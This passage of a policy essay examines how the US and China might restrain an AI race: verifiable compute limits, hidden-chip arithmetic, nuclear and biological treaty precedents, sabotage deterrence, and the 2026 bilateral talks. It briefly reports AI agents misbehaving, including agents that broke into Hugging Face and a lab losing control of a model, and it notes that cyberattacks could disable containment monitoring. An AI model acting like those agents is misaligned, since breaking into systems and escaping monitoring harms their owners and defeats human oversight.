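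AI may well be such an exception. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, as most frontier models are. The United States and China also have similar AI capabilities, so a treaty that made both publish their best test results might frighten whichever country was behind into skipping precautions.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's precautions matter too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state relies partly on the other to be careful. This version seems closer to AI, since a laboratory in second place can also lose control of a model.

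A large gap between rivals does not always make them more cautious either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is behind avoids risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. Between bitter enemies, a larger gap increases the risk. All of these models represent safety as a single quantity, so they apply to containment only where isolating and testing a system slows a state down.

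### Limits that a rival can check

Rivals can make a limit on AI work only if each can catch the other's cheating before it matters. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) say that any plan for such a limit must establish how long others would take to notice a violation, how long the cheater would need to gain a decisive advantage, and whether anyone could stop the cheater before then. It must also establish where each major power would stand if the agreement collapsed, and how to reach the agreement from the present situation.

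Computing power is the easiest thing to check because chips are physical objects, few factories make the best ones, and a single company, ASML, makes the machines those factories need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre, and could work inside known data centres, questioning staff and examining the hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares carrying out an unapproved training run under such inspection to taking off from a runway without air-traffic control noticing.

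Anthropic was less optimistic in a June 2026 report on AI that improves itself. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes the report's judgement that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. The two views are compatible. Inspectors can catch a forbidden run in a data centre they know about, but the danger is that a run takes place in one they haven't found.

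Suppose an agreement forbids any training run as large as three months' work on 100,000 chips. A state with 30,000 hidden chips would need ten months to complete such a run, and a state with 10,000 would need two and a half years, if the work divided perfectly. If inspectors took a year to find a hidden site and governments took another six months to act, they would stop only the 10,000-chip run. Better training methods would shorten both training times.

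The most detailed plan of this kind is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of chips, using audited sites, and would need one or two years to develop the verification technology. Even that coverage could leave enough chips for a forbidden run. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, the untracked 1.5% would be 300,000, three times as many as the forbidden run in the example needs. A cheater would still have to gather them in one country and power them without anyone noticing.

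Algorithms, training data and weights are much harder to track than chips, because people can copy them. States also have a reason to keep inspectors away from AI that they use for hacking. A state can let a rival count its missiles without making them less destructive, but a cyber weapon stops working once the target knows about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention two technical remedies. Cryptography might prove that a data centre's work had followed the rules without revealing what was computed, and hardware might block a dangerous training run unless several states approved it. Each state would need to examine such technology closely before trusting it, and might learn from this how to tamper with it.

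They also think simple rules, such as a ban on every computing cluster above a certain size, are easier to enforce. Containment depends on details that simple rules leave out. To check that a model under test has no internet connection, a foreign inspector would have to read logs and walk through laboratories that the inspector's own government would want to spy on. A treaty is therefore more likely to limit how powerful models become than to regulate how developers contain them. Such a limit would still help containment indirectly, because the systems developers had to contain would be less dangerous.

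### The treaty nobody could check

There is no clear historical case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but the great powers already had nuclear weapons, and British analysts thought biological ones would add negligibly to their deterrent. The signatories did not believe they could verify a ban, so they left verification out. They signed anyway because they did not consider violations a critical threat.

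The Soviet Union broke the convention on a huge scale. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed scores of people, and officials blamed tainted meat. A state that is hiding a programme must also hide its accidents, so it cannot warn neighbours, invite outside investigators or let other laboratories learn from the mistake. If an AI treaty without inspections drove research into secret laboratories, dangerous systems might end up with weaker containment than before.

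Superpowers have accepted inspections in other cases. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), this joint experiment helped advance arms control agreements. The later START treaties limited deployed nuclear warheads. By then, each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so more warheads added little. Agreements fared worse when a weapon looked newly useful. The United States left its treaty with Moscow on missile defences after the technology began to look workable.

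No one knows whether AI will reach a similar plateau. If developers find a reliable way to build safe systems, states may see little reason to risk building slightly more capable ones without it. If each increase in capability continues to bring a large advantage, the precedents for restraint are discouraging. Unlike a warhead, an AI system might do terrible damage to the state that owns it even if the state never uses it. A government that believes this has a reason for restraint that nuclear powers lacked.

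Even perfect inspections would not settle which country keeps the lead in AI. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the AI Futures Project makes its plan attractive to China by giving it algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would probably refuse these concessions. But a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like a way of holding China down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by both countries to limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research. It accepts that the agreement would have drawbacks of this kind, but holds that racing would be worse.

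Their reply is reasonable, but even a large shared danger can leave states little room to bargain. In the invented example with a 20% risk, each state gains 40 points when both stop racing and accept limits. But neither would concede more than 10 of those points to win the other's agreement, because it would then do better to race alone.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could restrain each other without a treaty. If one state bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with espionage and cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the bid. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

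The arithmetic of such a threat is simple. Suppose success would be worth G to the state making the bid, a sabotaged project would cost it C, and the chance of successful sabotage is q. The threat deters the bid if

qC > (1 − q)G.

If a state values the prize at nine times what it would lose to sabotage, q, the chance that a rival sabotages the project successfully, has to be above 90% to deter it. But the rival must notice the project in time, decide to attack and then succeed. If each of these is 80% likely, given the ones before it, q is 51%, which would deter a state only if the prize were worth no more than about as much as the loss.

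*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that q would be high. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons, so a strike on either's data centres would be extremely dangerous. Political leaders may also regard superintelligence as science fiction and hesitate to start a war over what looks like harmless computing. They might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But by then it might be too late for sabotage to work, and leaders would have to guess what to do with little time and poor information.

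Supporters can answer that the threat of sabotage doesn't depend on states trusting each other and already exists, since states will try to sabotage what frightens them with or without a doctrine. The threat could also support a treaty. Verification achieves little if nobody can stop a cheater, and a known ability to disrupt hidden data centres would help states enforce the treaty when inspectors found a violation. Using the threat this way seems better than relying on sabotage alone.

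The threat of sabotage could strengthen or weaken containment. A state that expects sabotage will protect its laboratories better, which also makes weights harder to steal. But it may scatter its data centres, conceal its tests and store spare copies of its best model in several places, so more people have access to the model and fewer outsiders can see how they use it. A cyberattack could also disable the monitoring that keeps a dangerous system under control.

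### Giving a rival something in return

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the main precedent for rewarding states for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they received help with peaceful nuclear energy. The superpowers, which had their own reasons to limit the spread of the bomb, offered security guarantees to states that complied and threatened some that did not. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

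The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained countries without nuclear weapons but did not limit how many the great powers could build. Similar terms might persuade smaller states to give up developing frontier AI in exchange for access to American or Chinese models, which they could use through the owner's servers without holding the weights. That would keep the most dangerous systems in fewer places, but it would not slow the United States or China, because the terms would not restrict them.

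*The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay on the website Just Security, proposes an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA but acknowledges difficulties. AI weapons may be much easier to hide than nuclear ones. Diplomats also negotiated the IAEA's founding terms when the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were a recent memory, and no AI accident has frightened governments as much.

In 1946, American officials proposed a bolder plan to restrain the leaders themselves. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report concluded unanimously that inspections could not provide security while nations ran their own nuclear programmes, because the same materials and knowledge served peaceful and military purposes. It recommended that an international body own and run the dangerous activities. This would have made inspection easier, since any national project of that kind would have been a violation in itself.

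Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. Under it, no country could have vetoed punishments for cheating, and the United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and would not surrender its veto. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had argued that the Soviets would soon build a bomb. President Truman believed they "never" would, but they tested one in 1949.

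Each side could reasonably fear losing out if the other backed out halfway. The Soviets would have opened their country to inspectors while the Americans still had the only bombs, and the Americans would have disarmed under the Soviet proposal before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. An AI agreement would face the same problem of who gives up what first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore think that verified limits may be easiest to agree on before any country gains a large lead.

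A smaller trade might be easier. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the weaker state agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The deal needs no outside enforcer, because a state that cheated would lose the other's cooperation. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the deal works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. Presumably a leader far ahead has little reason to share, and one barely ahead would risk its lead by helping its rival.

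Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib go further in Lawfare and argue for a joint US–China laboratory. They reason that coming second in a race for decisive military power could mean annihilation, so each country should prefer sharing the technology to gambling on winning the race. A joint laboratory would also need both governments' consent before anyone loosened containment, which is a stricter check than any company has.

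The obvious objection to the laboratory is that the United States would give away its lead and let Chinese officials near its best models. Each government could also copy the weights and continue alone. Giving both countries the same system at the same time would reduce the incentive to do this, but a country that secretly improved its copy could still gain a lead. The laboratory would therefore need the same controls on outside computing power as a treaty would, and those are the hardest part to build.

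### Slowing down from in front

The leading state might be able to slow down without anyone else's agreement. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can. Parrack assumes that slowing down would make AI safer. Parrack thinks a lead of a few months in research matters less than a lead of several years in computing power, and the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China.

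One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because researchers cannot divide the work perfectly among more machines, so Parrack estimates that the American laboratory would work about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could match the Chinese laboratory's pace with 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used 57%, twice what the Chinese laboratory has, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast on the same assumptions.

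The advantage is even larger in running finished models. If China spent half its computing power on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else. Even if its models were no better than China's, it could run far more of them, including several to defend against each attacking model.

Parrack adds that racing may save less time than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier developer might lose no time overall.

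In the invented example, the argument amounts to reducing the loss from falling behind. If a state with a large computing advantage would lose only 10 points by holding back while its rival raced, it would do better to hold back whenever racing added more than a 10% risk of catastrophe. This would be true whatever the rival did, so the state would not need to trust or inspect anyone.

Theft is the greatest threat to this plan. A rival that steals the weights or copies the research methods gets most of the benefit of American spending, and developers are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state. Parrack replies that pacing would give developers time to improve their security. They would have to use the time that way, and the government would probably have to pay or compel them to, since the improvements may not be profitable.

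Chinese open-weight models are only a few months behind American ones, so any long slowdown would soon erase America's lead in quality. Parrack's argument still holds only if the number of models a country can run matters more than how good its best one is. That seems right for most economic work, but less so for finding a flaw in a rival's defences, when a slightly better model may succeed where a thousand worse ones fail. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to work. And slower development in America would not prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory, whose managers might take more risks if they saw a chance to overtake.

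A government could slow AI development on its own for a few months and reverse course if its rival sped up, which makes this much less risky than a treaty. Based on the computing figures, the United States seems to have more room to slow down than its officials admit.

### What Washington and Beijing want

The American and Chinese governments both say they want to reduce the risks of AI, but neither has offered to limit its own development. When the heads of American AI companies called for pacing in September 2026, Trump refused to slow down because China might catch up. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry, Guo Jiakun, accused the companies of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", and Beijing likened the calls to a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's essay had made this criticism easier by warning that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger to the world. A Chinese official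 could easily conclude that pacing was meant to keep China behind the United States.

Western analysts disagree about what China wants. Gordon Goldstein, writing on the Council on Foreign Relations' website, thinks it has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce America's advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, and warns the United States against provoking it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls China's domestic AI rules, which require models to be registered and tested, the most extensive and detailed in the world. It thinks China and the United States would both gain by sharing their testing methods.

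Official talks between the United States and China have moved quickly since May, when the two governments agreed to them at a summit in Beijing (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Their negotiators held the first AI dialogue in September during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

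Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release. But Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails at the time of the September agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The promise resembles the Biological Weapons Convention in that neither country can check whether the other is keeping it, and each gives up little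 by keeping it because it already wants its generals in charge.

In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two policies fit together from Washington's point of view, since export controls protect the lead that might make restraint feasible, but Beijing probably sees them as a reason to develop AI faster.

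American specialists disagree about how much to seek from the dialogue. In Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, expects the dialogue to produce a way of managing crises but no arms control. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests that the two governments use the talks to prepare verification measures now, so that they could act if they later wanted limits. This is sensible because inspections take years to develop and the preparation commits nobody. Negotiators could also build on the 14 rounds of unofficial AI talks that CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held with the Brookings Institution since 2019.

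The incident channel is the part of the talks closest to containment. The governments have not said who will staff it, what counts as an incident or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without answers, one country could mistake the other's accident for an attack. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing would have had no obvious way to tell that nobody in America had ordered the break-in.

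A working channel for warning rivals about break-ins would give each government a reason to watch its own developers more closely, because it can only report the break-ins it knows about.
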